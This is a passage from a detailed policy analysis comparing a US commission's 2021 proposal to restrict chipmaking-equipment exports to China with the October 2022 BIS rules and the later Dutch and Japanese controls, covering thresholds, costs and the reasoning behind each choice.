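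But Rubio and McCaul wanted to go further than the commission. They asked Commerce to apply the foreign direct product rule to SMIC, so that American law would cover machines from any country if they contained American technology. Like the commission, they wanted a stricter test at 16nm, and they had already asked Raimondo's predecessor to rewrite the SMIC listing with that threshold and the words "capable of producing" in place of "uniquely required".

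The White House did not comment when commissioners testified to the House Armed Services Committee on 12 March, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Improved Export Controls, CFIUS Requirements Needed to Counter China Tech* (2021). Much of the testimony in that account concerned foreign investment, not lithography, but Eric Schmidt told the committee that the country needed a strategy for advanced chip manufacturing.

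In January, before the report appeared, the equipment makers' trade group, SEMI, urged Raimondo to work with allies when restricting sales to China (Freifeld, 2021, *Chip industry group urges Biden admin to review export controls on China*). The commission's plan met that request, at least in form. Opinion was still divided in April, when Commerce received comments on the chip supply chain. One commenter wanted to allow only "limited transfers of less advanced" equipment to China, while several technology companies wanted the government to strengthen domestic production without changing export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily (2021). In June, a White House review of supply chains favoured targeted controls on chipmaking equipment (Baker McKenzie, 2021, *Biden Administration Supply Chain Reports*).

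## Why did the commission choose machines rather than chips, algorithms or data?

The commission worried about China's use of AI in war and surveillance. Lithography machines are only indirectly connected to those uses, since they make the chips that fill the data centres where engineers train AI systems. In its draft of January 2021, the commission explained that it wanted to act this early in the chain because it was looking for "choke points" where controls would hurt a rival much more than American industry. It admitted that these were becoming hard to find, because AI relies on goods and ideas that civilian companies trade all over the world.

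Its case for chipmaking equipment comes to this:

1. Advanced AI depends increasingly on high-end computing power.
2. China relies on foreign firms for its high-end chips.
3. The United States and its allies dominate the market for the machines that make such chips.
4. By withholding the machines, they can therefore hinder China from making those chips itself, at a small cost to their own companies.

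The commission kept this reasoning in its final report. The *Blueprint for Action* refers readers to Chapter 14 for the details and repeats the conclusion that such controls could have a significant effect at "relatively minimal cost".

To support the first premise, the commission cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than a tenfold increase each year. Older chips can do the same calculations, but less efficiently. Saif Khan, in the CSET brief that the commission cited, estimated that chips just outside a 16nm threshold cost about five times as much as 5nm chips for the same work. China could therefore still have AI without advanced chips, but it would pay more. The extra cost matters most for projects that need enormous amounts of computing and less for military systems that need few chips.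 Khan noted that the US Defense Department uses less than 1% of the world's chip output.

The third premise was the most secure. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), another CSET paper that the commission cited, put the American share of the equipment market at 47%, the Japanese share at 30% and the Dutch share at 17%. American machines are essential to nearly every chip factory in China, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. McGuire (2025), who had worked for the commission, still told Congress that equipment controls were the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States had.

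The argument leaves out a step. The commission was willing to let Chinese companies go on buying the best American AI chips, and a company that can import chips doesn't need a Chinese fab. Flynn and Khan both supplied that step by arguing that if China could not make advanced chips, it would stay dependent on democracies for them, and those countries could refuse particular buyers. Khan wanted them to refuse the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human rights violators and anyone working with the Chinese military, but to sell freely for civilian uses.

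The commission proposed a much weaker version of this second stage, asking sellers only for certificates and quarterly reports. Its equipment ban would therefore have done little to limit Chinese AI in the near term. The main benefit would have come later, if the United States decided to cut off chips and China had no advanced fabs to replace them.

### Algorithms, data and chips

Flynn considered whether export controls would work on each ingredient of AI. The worst candidate was general-purpose AI software, the free libraries that programmers use to build AI systems. American companies publish these libraries because outside programmers improve the code for free and new employees arrive already knowing how to use it. A control would have to stop these companies from sharing code they want to share. Flynn also expected it to drive foreign researchers out of the United States and damage the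 government's relations with Silicon Valley.

Export controls might work on software built for a single military job, because its developers spend heavily on it and have good reason to guard it, but American control lists already covered most of it. The commission agreed on both points and added that a badly worded control on algorithms could restrict many ordinary commercial products.

The commission said much less about data. It considered large sets of sensitive data a possible target, but thought controls on them would face similar problems. Flynn thought the munitions list already covered data for training military systems, and that controls on most other datasets would fail. The commission suggested that allies instead agree on standards for transferring important datasets securely.

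General-purpose chips failed the test for a different reason. In its draft, the commission argued that too many countries could make them, so China would buy elsewhere and American firms would lose the business. In the *Blueprint*, it put more weight on the damage to the American chip industry.

The most advanced AI chips are harder to dismiss, because on supply alone they were about as good a chokepoint as lithography. According to Khan's CSET brief, American firms designed all of the world's server-grade graphics processors, which handle much of AI training. Only American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies had fabs that could make chips at 10nm or below.

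Khan objected to a broad ban on chips mainly because of the cost. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, which helped keep the sellers ahead. By comparison, Khan put China's subsidies to its own chip industry at $15 billion a year.

Flynn objected that a chip ban would lead China to make its own chips, and gave the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer as an example. After the US government stopped Intel from shipping processors for Chinese supercomputers, the machine's builders used a Chinese design. Less than a year and a half later, TaihuLight became the fastest computer in the world, and it remained so for two years. Hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel might have earned went to the Chinese processor industry. Flynn added that the Chinese processors may have been made with imported equipment. So if governments restrict chips before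 equipment, China has both a reason to build fabs and the means to equip them.

### Which machines to restrict

Khan compared three ways to restrict equipment. The simplest was to control lithography alone, which needed the agreement of only two other governments. A fab that can't buy lithography machines for a new production line has no use for the etching and deposition machines, so officials would not have to review those sales separately. But the plan would fail if the Dutch refused, and it would let China concentrate its money on developing lithography machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the leading Chinese lithography firm, was already planning an immersion machine for 28nm chips, though Khan expected it to process wafers at less than a third of the speed of the best foreign models.

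If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could control other equipment, such as tools for atomic layer etching, ion implantation and measurement. Khan thought Japan was likely to cooperate. But China was more likely to succeed in building these machines than lithography machines, so the controls might not work for as long. Many of the machines also serve a wide range of nodes, so officials would have to judge each license application by the fab that was buying. Khan thought buyers were unlikely to secretly move a machine to a more advanced fab, because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the supplier's help to install.

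The broadest option was to control both groups. This was the most complicated, but China would then have to replace every kind of machine at once. It would also help diplomatically, because the United States makes no advanced lithography machines, and giving up sales of its own equipment would show the Dutch and the Japanese that it was sharing the cost.

The commission's proposal was closest to the lithography option, with other equipment left for later. This was a simple first step, but the Netherlands and Japan would have had to give up sales before the United States committed to new controls on its own machines. Khan pointed out that American firms would still have lost some business, because Chinese fabs without lithography machines would buy less of the other equipment. Khan also suggested exempting fabs in China owned by American, Taiwanese or South Korean companies if they followed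 the allies' rules on chips, but the commission did not include this exemption.

Khan estimated the effects of a ban by threshold, not separately for each option:

| Nodes under the ban | Cost of chips outside the ban, relative to 5nm | Projected Chinese equipment spending at those nodes, 2021 | Toolmakers' lost gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
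| 28nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 16nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 5nm and below | Less than 2 times | None | Minimal |

Gross margin is the share of sales revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods. Khan assumed that American, Japanese and Dutch firms had 94% of the market, that their gross margin was 45%, and that sales would stay low for two years. At 16nm this gives $1.1 billion × 0.94 × 0.45 × 2, or a little over $0.9 billion.

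These figures may help explain why the commission moved its threshold from 45nm to 16nm. Khan estimated that the change reduced the loss to toolmakers by almost 90%. Khan still expected a 16nm threshold to be highly effective in the medium or long term, because China wasn't seriously trying to build machines for those nodes.

However, the low figure counts only what Chinese fabs would spend on production at 16nm and below. Chinese fabs also used immersion machines for 28nm and 40nm chips, so if governments had blocked all exports of immersion machines to China, the cost would probably have been much closer to the figures in the first two rows of the table.

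### Wearing out the machines China already had

The commission also expected the controls to reduce production on lines that were already running. In theory, losing machines at the slowest step of production reduces the whole fab's output. If lithography is that step and a fab can't repair two of its ten immersion machines, output falls by about a fifth. The fab can strip one broken machine for parts to fix the other, but it then loses the stripped machine permanently.

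Khan's CSET brief calls this effect "more speculative" than the effect on new fabs. The machines could take years to fall into disrepair, and Chinese fabs were stockpiling. China imported more American equipment than Taiwan did, despite having far less fab capacity. Repairs depend on knowledge as much as on parts. Khan wrote that the mechanism could work only if governments also controlled technical data, since otherwise American, Japanese and Dutch firms could keep offering repair services. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* also recommends tighter controls on technical data. The commission's equipment proposal did not mention technical data or servicing.

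A quicker way to stop a running fab is to withhold photoresist, which it uses up constantly. Khan listed this as a separate option, but the commission did not propose it. Similar restrictions were still under discussion years later. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* called for countrywide controls on components and consumables. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, supported a bill that would ban servicing at advanced Chinese fabs.

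SMIC also had little advanced production to lose as its machines wore out. In early 2020 it earned only 1.3% of its revenue from 14nm chips. Export controls would have had a larger effect by stopping SMIC from adding to that capacity.

Khan's historical example was the Soviet Union. In 1986 the CIA estimated that without Western chip technology, the Soviet lag of eight to nine years would have grown by another decade, and output of the larger chips would have fallen by at least 90%. This supports the idea that a chip industry can depend heavily on foreign machines. But the CIA also estimated that the Soviets had acquired more than 3,000 of those machines since the early 1970s, despite Western controls.

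### The jet engine precedent

The commission's draft cited American export controls on jet engine technology as a precedent. It said the controls had for nearly 30 years "stymied" the Chinese government's efforts to build a modern military engine. The commission's web summary of the final chapter repeats the general claim that controls can preserve a military advantage for a long time, but omits the jet engine example.

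The example shows that money and determination may not be enough to copy a very complex machine, even over decades. It is weaker evidence that export controls caused the delay, because engines are hard to build with or without controls. China could also buy foreign engines. Russia began making significant sales to China in the 1990s, according to CSIS's *Powering Proliferation*, although Russian engines were not competitive with Western ones. China's own engines still lagged, which suggests that the difficulty of the technology accounted for much of the delay.

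Defects are less of an obstacle in chipmaking than in jet engines, because an unreliable engine can bring down an aircraft, while a fab that spoils half its chips can still sell the other half, and a government can cover the loss. But China could buy jet engines from Russia, whereas no country outside the American alliance system could sell China advanced lithography machines. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) calls controls on tools and subsystems a "jet-engine strategy" and warns that they could impose significant costs on American and partner firms.

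### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Those costs were a serious objection in 2021. China provided 29% of revenue at Applied Materials, 28% at Nikon, 18% at Tokyo Electron and 15% at ASML, according to CSET. Toolmakers pay for research out of their sales, so a lasting loss of Chinese sales could have eroded the lead that the controls relied on.

Khan argued that the toolmakers' losses would not last, because the world needs roughly the same number of chips wherever the fabs are. If Chinese fabs couldn't expand, fabs elsewhere would, and they would order the same kinds of machines. He acknowledged that toolmakers would lose the extra purchases that Chinese subsidies had encouraged. To help them through the years of lower sales, he proposed giving each toolmaker research funding equal to the gross margin it lost.

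In the *Blueprint*, the commission argued that its proposed tax credit would lead to new American fabs, which would replace the Chinese customers that equipment makers lost because of the export controls. It expected this to make allied governments more willing to join the controls.

If world demand for chips is fixed, as Khan assumed, an American subsidy mainly affects where new fabs are built. A fab may be built in Arizona instead of Taiwan, but toolmakers sell the same number of machines either way. The subsidy helps them only if it leads chipmakers to build sooner or to build more. Any help would also come later than the controls, because the government could start refusing licences quickly, but Congress had to pass the tax credit and a new fab takes years to build. In its draft executive order, the commission spoke only of policies to "partially offset" the costs to American firms.

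A ban on lithography machines could also push China to build its own faster, just as a ban on Intel's processors may have encouraged it to design processors. Flynn replied that equipment was much harder to copy. ASML's EUV machines cost $116 million each, and even ASML could not make them fast enough to meet demand. Flynn also observed that existing equipment controls had led to little substitution. But this is weak evidence, because officials usually granted licences for machines a generation or two behind the best, so Chinese fabs had little reason to try worse Chinese ones.

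Khan took the risk more seriously. Only 8% of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese chip subsidies had gone to equipment and materials, against 65% to fabs, so the government had plenty of room to redirect money. He expected China to need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines, and thought it might never succeed. He also thought a ban would hurt Chinese toolmakers, who would lose access to foreign machines they could take apart and might lose advanced Chinese fabs as customers. But a ban could instead win them customers, because a fab that can't import a machine has a strong reason to buy a Chinese one, put up with its faults and help the maker fix them.

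Analysts still disagree about how much export controls have driven China's efforts to replace foreign equipment. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that American controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to replace American equipment, while CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* emphasises that China had wanted to end its dependence on foreign equipment long before the controls expanded. Both could be right, since controls can speed up a programme they did not start.

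## How closely did the October 2022 US rules follow the proposal?

The SMIC listing of December 2020 remained the main American restriction on sales of chipmaking equipment to China until the summer of 2022. The Biden administration then tightened controls, first through private letters to toolmakers and then through a public rule on 7 October. The October rule has the same 16nm threshold as the commission's proposal and the same policy of refusing licences by default. But its new list of restricted machines contains no lithography equipment, and the administration acted before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join. It also restricted the AI chips that the commission had been willing to let American firms sell.

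### The letters to toolmakers

In late July 2022 Tim Archer, the chief executive of Lam Research, told analysts that the US government was extending its restrictions to fabs in China "operating below 14 nanometers", according to the Taipei Times (2022). KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, confirmed that his company had received a similar notice. *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip* (Freifeld and Alper, 2022) reported that Applied Materials had received one too. These were "is informed" letters, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of sale. A letter takes effect much faster than a regulation, but it binds only the company that receives it.

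Unlike the SMIC listing, the letters applied to advanced fabs in China generally, probably including one owned by TSMC. Whether a supplier needed a licence depended on what the fab made, not on whether advanced chips "uniquely required" the item. A supplier could therefore no longer avoid stricter treatment by pointing out that its etching machine also worked at older nodes.

The letters seem to have had little immediate effect on sales. Commerce had already been refusing many licences at 14nm, according to people who spoke to the Taipei Times, and Wallace saw no material impact on KLA. Archer understood the letters to exclude memory chips. Accounts differ on whether the letters covered 14nm itself or only newer nodes. The difference mattered because 14nm was SMIC's best process, and SMIC was the only Chinese company using it, according to Caixin's *U.S. Expands Ban on Sales of Chipmaking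 Gear to China* (2022).

In August Commerce sent letters to Nvidia and AMD that stopped unlicensed sales of several AI chips to China. A senior Commerce official told Freifeld and Alper that the department generally looks to turn such letters into regulations.

### A list of deposition machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages. Its equipment controls applied from 7 October, its limits on what Americans could do from 12 October, and its controls on chips and supercomputers from 21 October.

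BIS added entry 3B090 to the Commerce Control List. It covers eleven kinds of deposition machine and parts specially designed for them. An exporter needs a licence to send any of these, or the related software and technical data, to China, whoever the buyer is.

The descriptions are narrow and technical, and most concern the tiny metal contacts and wires that connect transistors, where a gap in the metal can spoil the connection. One covers machines that can fill a space with tungsten or cobalt and leave no gap larger than 3nm. Another covers machines that can fill openings narrower than 40nm and more than five times as deep as they are wide (for example, 30nm wide and more than 150nm deep), without any gap, at temperatures below 500°C. An official can compare these figures with a machine's specifications. The commission had given no comparable test for its "more sophisticated" immersion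 machines.

### A control on advanced fabs

Most chipmaking equipment falls outside those eleven descriptions. For that equipment, BIS wrote an end-use control. A company needs a licence to supply any item subject to US export law for chip production in China if it knows that the fab makes any of the following:

- logic chips, which do calculations, at the 16/14nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors
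- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at a half-pitch of 18nm or less
- NAND flash memory, which stores data without power, with 128 layers or more

In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat strip of silicon. In the common non-planar design, the silicon stands up as a fin and the gate wraps around it, which gives better control of the current. Most chipmakers adopted fins at the 16nm or 14nm generation. Node names are only trade names, so a fab could call its 14nm process "17nm". The transistor test helps with this problem because the chips would still have fins.

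The 18nm DRAM threshold refers to a dimension of the chip. The best immersion machine can print a half-pitch of roughly 39nm in one exposure, more than twice the threshold, so a fab using immersion machines would need multipatterning to reach 18nm. NAND makers increase capacity largely by stacking more layers, so BIS set the NAND threshold as a layer count instead of a line width.

The commission had set no separate thresholds for memory. Its focus on lithography would also have suited NAND poorly, because building a taller stack depends heavily on deposition and etching. BIS set a NAND threshold that Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory, had already reached with its 128-layer chips, according to Caixin's *China Chip Gear Ban May Whack $2.5 Billion Off Lam’s Revenue* (2022). SMIC's 14nm process also met the logic threshold, so the rule threatened existing fabs as well as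 future ones.

CSIS uses SMIC to show how the two equipment controls work together. Licence applications to supply any American equipment to SMIC's 14nm fabs face a presumption of denial. Its 28nm fabs can still buy American machines that work at many nodes, but not the eleven listed kinds. Because the 14nm restriction applies to the whole facility, a supplier could need a licence even for a machine that would make older chips, if it were going to a fab that also made 14nm chips.

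This control depends on the seller knowing what its customer makes. BIS partly addressed this by also requiring a licence when a seller knows that an item will go to a Chinese fab but does not know whether the fab crosses a threshold. This added requirement covers chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology, but not every ordinary item. A seller therefore gains little by not finding out what a fab makes. A fab could still mislead a seller about its production, though BIS told exporters to check other available information as well as the customer's statement. Despite the commission's doubts about end-use controls, BIS relied on one for most chipmaking equipment.

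The end-use control also applies to China's own toolmakers. Companies need a licence to supply any item subject to US law that they know will help develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, if the equipment appears in certain entries on the control list. One entry includes lithography machines that print patterns smaller than 2,500nm, so an American firm could need a licence to sell parts for a Chinese machine that was decades behind the best. The commission had proposed controls on specialised components for EUV machines, but nothing this broad. The provision bears directly on a weakness in the commission's plan, that China might respond to a ban by building its own machines.

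### Limits on American engineers

BIS also restricted the activities of "US persons", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They now needed a licence to ship or service goods that US export law did not cover, or to help others ship them, if they knew the goods would be used at a fab above any of the three thresholds. For the eleven kinds of deposition machine, the restriction applied whatever the fab made.

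The new rule's limits on American workers gave the United States some influence over immersion lithography. ASML had long said that most of its machines were outside US export law. Under the rule, an American engineer at ASML would need a licence to repair one at SMIC's 14nm fab, but a Dutch colleague without US citizenship or permanent residence would not. Caixin reported that American companies withdrew employees from SMIC and Yangtze Memory within weeks.

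These limits rested on the government's legal power to control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that advanced chips could help China design nuclear weapons and missiles, and that military-civil fusion made it hard for an American supplier to tell how the chips would be used. The rule therefore discusses nuclear weapons at length. But CSIS notes that official justifications of this kind mainly show that an action fits the government's legal powers. They are an imperfect guide to which dangers worried officials most.

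### Chinese-owned and foreign-owned fabs

BIS applied a presumption of denial to the listed deposition machines, the end-use control and the activities of US persons. The main exception was for fabs in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or in one of two groups of trusted countries. BIS would review license applications for those fabs case by case, considering the level of technology, the fab's customers and its compliance plans. The exception did not cover sales under the end-use control where the seller did not know what the fab made, or supplies for making chipmaking equipment.

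TSMC, for example, was making 16nm chips in China. Soon after the rule came out, Commerce gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep buying American equipment for their advanced fabs there. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, said in February 2023 that the government would probably cap the level of technology those fabs could reach. These authorisations resemble the exception Khan had suggested and the commission left out.

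### The proposal and the rule compared

| | The commission, March 2021 | The BIS rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines named | EUV and immersion lithography machines, as the main examples of "high-end" equipment | Eleven kinds of deposition machine, plus any equipment subject to US law that is going to an advanced fab |
| Threshold | 16nm and below | Logic at 16/14nm or with non-planar transistors, DRAM at 18nm half-pitch, NAND with 128 layers |
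| Licence policy | Presumptive denial for China | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for many foreign-owned fabs |
| Components and servicing | Specialised components for EUV machines, with no measure on servicing | Parts for the listed machines, all items for advanced fabs, and servicing by US persons |
| AI chips | Sellers' certificates and quarterly reports, without a licence | A licence requirement for powerful chips, with a presumption of denial |
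| Order of action | Agreement with the Netherlands and Japan first, then possible controls on other equipment | American controls first, while talks with allies continued |
| Expert consultation | Comments from advisory committees before BIS issues a rule | Public comments after BIS had issued the rule |
| Stated aim | A two-generation lead over China in advanced chips | Limits on China's ability to make or obtain chips for weapons, military modernisation and surveillance |

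The rules follow the proposal most closely on the threshold. TSMC's 16nm process and SMIC's 14nm process belong to the same generation, so BIS's "16/14nm" threshold is in practice the same as the commission's. But the commission wanted to restrict any machine capable of making 16nm chips, while BIS based its restrictions on what the fab was actually making, except for the eleven listed kinds of machine. If BIS had applied its end-use test to immersion machines from every country, a 28nm fab could still have bought one. Under the commission's proposal, governments would normally have refused the sale if the machine could also make 16nm chips.

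BIS's approach cost toolmakers less in one respect, because it let them keep much of their business with older fabs, as Khan had assumed when estimating the cost of a 16nm threshold. But the rule also covered advanced memory, and Lam was a key supplier to Yangtze Memory. Caixin warned in a headline that the ban might reduce Lam's revenue by $2.5 billion.

The other main match was the policy of refusing licences by default. The October rules were closer to the commission's general policy on this than BIS's earlier SMIC listing, under which it had presumed denial for only a few items. BIS went further than the commission on repairs. The commission had named only parts for EUV machines, while BIS restricted parts for the listed deposition machines and excluded them from the usual licence exception for replacement parts. The end-use control also covered parts for all other American machines in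 advanced fabs. But owners of restricted AI chips could generally still have lawfully purchased chips repaired under the replacement-parts exception.

### Why the list covered deposition and not lithography

Immersion machines remained in an older entry on the American control list, which required a licence to export them to Iran, Syria or North Korea but not to China. The end-use control covered them only when they were subject to US law and going to a fab that met that control's criteria. So the first American rule largely left out the type of machine that the commission had wanted all three governments to restrict.

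American firms were strong in deposition, but they did not make advanced lithography machines. CSIS wrote that the eleven listed kinds of deposition machine had no foreign substitutes and were useful only for advanced chips. By banning their export, the US could therefore hurt Chinese fabs immediately, without needing another government to act and without stopping sales to older fabs. A similar US control on immersion lithography might have covered few machines, if ASML was right that most of its products were outside US law.

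In a sense, the new list met the commission's test for export controls. The commission wanted coordination with allies that could make the same technology, and according to CSIS, no ally was then making substitutes for these eleven kinds of machine. The end-use control is harder to reconcile with the test, because it also stopped American firms from supplying advanced Chinese fabs with ordinary etching, deposition and inspection machines, many of which Japanese or European rivals also sold.

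The administration knew that acting alone was risky. CSIS estimated that China might need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but could restart its fabs in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had avoided some of these markets because American firms were so strong in them. If American firms had to leave China, the sales available there might justify the cost of developing competing machines.

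CSIS gives two reasons why the United States moved first anyway. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, so a long negotiation would have given them time to stockpile. The administration also wanted to show its allies that it would bear costs itself before asking them to do the same. Khan had made a similar argument for including American machines, but under the commission's sequence the allies would have borne costs first.

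American officials had been pressing the Netherlands and Japan to restrict ASML and Nikon before the October controls, and CSIS says they consulted key allies while designing the rule. But they did not wait for an agreement, and Time called the controls "fundamentally unilateral". BIS also described the new list controls as unilateral and said it would replace them with multilateral ones if an international export control body adopted controls on the same items. Its later rules applied more directly to Dutch and Japanese machines.

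The need for speed also explains why BIS skipped the expert review that the commission wanted. The commission had urged Commerce to use the legal procedure for controlling emerging and foundational technologies, which includes a period for public comment before a control takes effect. BIS wrote that it would not use this procedure because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. Instead, it accepted comments until 12 December, two months after the equipment controls took effect.

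The rule mentions extensive consideration within the US government but no advice from outside experts, though officials could have consulted some privately. The commission's procedure might have caught technical mistakes, but Chinese fabs would also have learned from it which machines to buy before the deadline.

### Chips and supercomputers

The rule departed from the proposal most in its treatment of AI chips. The seller needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, rather than the certificate and quarterly report in the proposal. This applied whether the buyer was an ordinary internet company or a military laboratory.

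BIS also restricted chips and other goods for Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations per second, or 200 quadrillion at lower precision, and fits into 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a large house. New foreign direct product rules extended these restrictions to many chips made abroad with American technology. The rules also covered foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

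BIS expected the rule to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, including about 1,600 for advanced chips and the computers containing them, 50 for the listed deposition machines and 25 for the end-use control on chipmaking. It therefore expected most of the new paperwork to come from a kind of control that the commission had advised against. These figures do not measure how much trade the rule stopped, since a company that expects a refusal may not apply.

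The October rules restricted both chips and the machines that make them, which closed a gap in the commission's plan. That plan had left Chinese companies free to import the chips that China could not make. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* describes the October policy as an attempt to ensure that China could not replace what the United States would no longer sell. Restricting both at once also avoided the danger that Flynn had seen in restricting chips before equipment. But the policy was much broader than Khan's version of this strategy, which would have allowed chip sales to ordinary civilian buyers to continue.

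### From two generations to the largest possible lead

Three weeks before BIS issued the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described a change in the aim of export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but that this no longer suited the strategic environment. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

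The old approach closely resembles the two-generation goal that the commission had asked the government to formally adopt. Sullivan did not attribute it to the commission, but his audience knew the idea well. He was speaking at a summit held by an organisation that Eric Schmidt chaired and Robert Work advised, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Economy Interim Panel Report* (2022). Sullivan also recalled speaking at the commission a little over a year earlier.

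The difference matters in practice as the best chipmakers advance. Suppose they move from 5nm to 3nm and then to 2nm, counting 16nm, 10nm, 7nm, 5nm, 3nm and 2nm as successive generations. A chipmaker two generations behind would move from 10nm to 7nm and then to 5nm, so a government that wanted only a two-generation lead could relax its controls over time. If it kept the threshold at 16nm, the gap would grow from three generations to five. The BIS rule contains no schedule for relaxing the threshold, which fits Sullivan's aim. The commission's proposal had no schedule either, so its equipment ban might have produced the same growing gap, whatever the commission's stated goal.

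The new aim helps most to explain the controls on chips. A country trying to stay two generations ahead in making chips can still sell its best ones to a rival, but those sales are a problem if it wants the largest possible lead in computing. The new aim also fits the decisions to restrict memory production and to deny American parts to Chinese toolmakers, both of which went beyond keeping Chinese logic chips a fixed distance behind.

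Sullivan's speech suggests another reason for the administration's greater ambition. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies restricted Russia's access to technology. Sullivan thought these restrictions showed that export controls were more than a preventive tool, because they could harm an adversary and eventually weaken its forces on the battlefield. The commission had expected controls only to slow competitors.

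The speech explains only part of the rule. The choice of deposition machines had more to do with what American firms made and what American law could reach. BIS also let Chinese fabs above the thresholds, such as those making 28nm chips, keep buying most American equipment, so officials were still weighing the size of the lead against the cost to American companies. The goal of a lead "as large as possible" gave them no way to strike that balance and, unlike the commission's numerical goal, set no point at which the lead would be large enough.

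## Did the Netherlands and Japan align as the commission wanted?

Both governments did part of what the commission wanted. In 2023 each began requiring licences to export immersion lithography machines and other advanced equipment. But the first Dutch rule covered only the newer immersion models, and neither government announced that it would refuse Chinese buyers by default. The United States then restricted some of the older Dutch machines itself, until the Dutch government took over the licensing in 2024.

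### What Washington needed from its allies

The October 2022 rules stopped most sales of American equipment to China's advanced fabs but left two ways around them. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could develop substitutes for the American machines, and Chinese fabs could keep buying advanced lithography machines, which no American firm makes. According to CSIS, Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99% of the 2019 market for steppers and scanners, the machines that project patterns onto wafers. Soon after the rules took effect, an American official told Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", which Allen and Goldston quote in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*.

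In December 2022 the Commerce Department put SMEE, China's leading lithography firm, on the Entity List. CSIS thought this probably made an agreement easier, because SMEE would have more trouble getting foreign components and therefore winning the customers that Washington wanted ASML and Nikon to give up.

The three governments reached an agreement in late January 2023 but published nothing. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because they still had details to work out, and SemiAnalysis described the agreement as verbal. CSIS's sources confirmed that, as part of the agreement, the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and stop their companies from supplying substitutes for the equipment that American firms could no longer sell there.

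Nobody outside the talks knew which lithography machines counted as advanced. CSIS inferred that the restrictions started at immersion lithography, partly because BIS had adopted a 16nm threshold and the commission had proposed restricting EUV and immersion machines at that threshold. SemiAnalysis had also heard that the lithography restrictions covered only immersion machines, which it considered far too narrow.

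The governments probably kept quiet to avoid Chinese retaliation, but their silence makes it hard to judge whether they kept their promises. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch could switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change.

### Japan's 23 types of equipment

Japan announced its controls in March 2023 and put them into effect in July. They cover 23 types of equipment, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. The list includes machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and heat treatment, machines that coat and inspect photomasks (the plates that hold the circuit pattern), and lithography machines that match or outperform those using 193nm light. Nikon, Tokyo Electron, Screen Holdings and Advantest all make equipment on the list.

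This was a wider range of machines than the commission had first asked Japan to restrict. The commission had emphasised lithography and left etching for a possible later stage. Japan had to restrict more types of machine to honour the January understanding, because Tokyo Electron was one of the few companies that could have supplied replacements for American etching and deposition machines.

Japan was less strict in applying the list. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the trade minister, said the government did not have "one particular country in mind", and the controls apply whatever the destination. In July 2023 Reuters reported that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. Nishimura also expected little effect on Japanese companies' earnings. Nikon and Tokyo Electron both sold heavily to China, so his forecast makes sense only if the list covered a small part of those sales or if officials meant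 to approve many of them.

Japan's official reason was peace and security, a general aim of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Giving that reason allowed the government to act without accusing China. Nishimura also promised more money for Rapidus, a Japanese company developing advanced chip production, which fitted the commission's advice to pair controls with support for industry.

### The Dutch limit of 1.50 nanometres

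Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, announced the Dutch controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. She said they were meant to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid unwanted long-term dependence on other countries, and maintain Dutch technological leadership. The letter did not mention China or the United States.

Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) requires a licence to export a 193nm lithography machine from the Netherlands if the machine meets two criteria. The government gazette published the rule on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

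The first test concerns the finest pattern that the machine can print. It uses the same limit as the Wassenaar Arrangement, 45nm, and the same formula, but with a k1 of 0.25 instead of 0.35. For the best immersion machines, this gives:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 193}{1.35} \approx 36\text{nm}$$

The Dutch changed one constant in Wassenaar's formula, so the limit covered machines it had narrowly missed before. A dry machine with a numerical aperture of 0.93 comes out at about 52nm under the new formula, so it still falls outside the limit.

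The second test is overlay, the precision with which a machine lines up each pattern with the previous one. The rule covers machines whose maximum overlay error is 1.50nm or less. In ASML's range, that meant the NXT:2000i and later immersion models.

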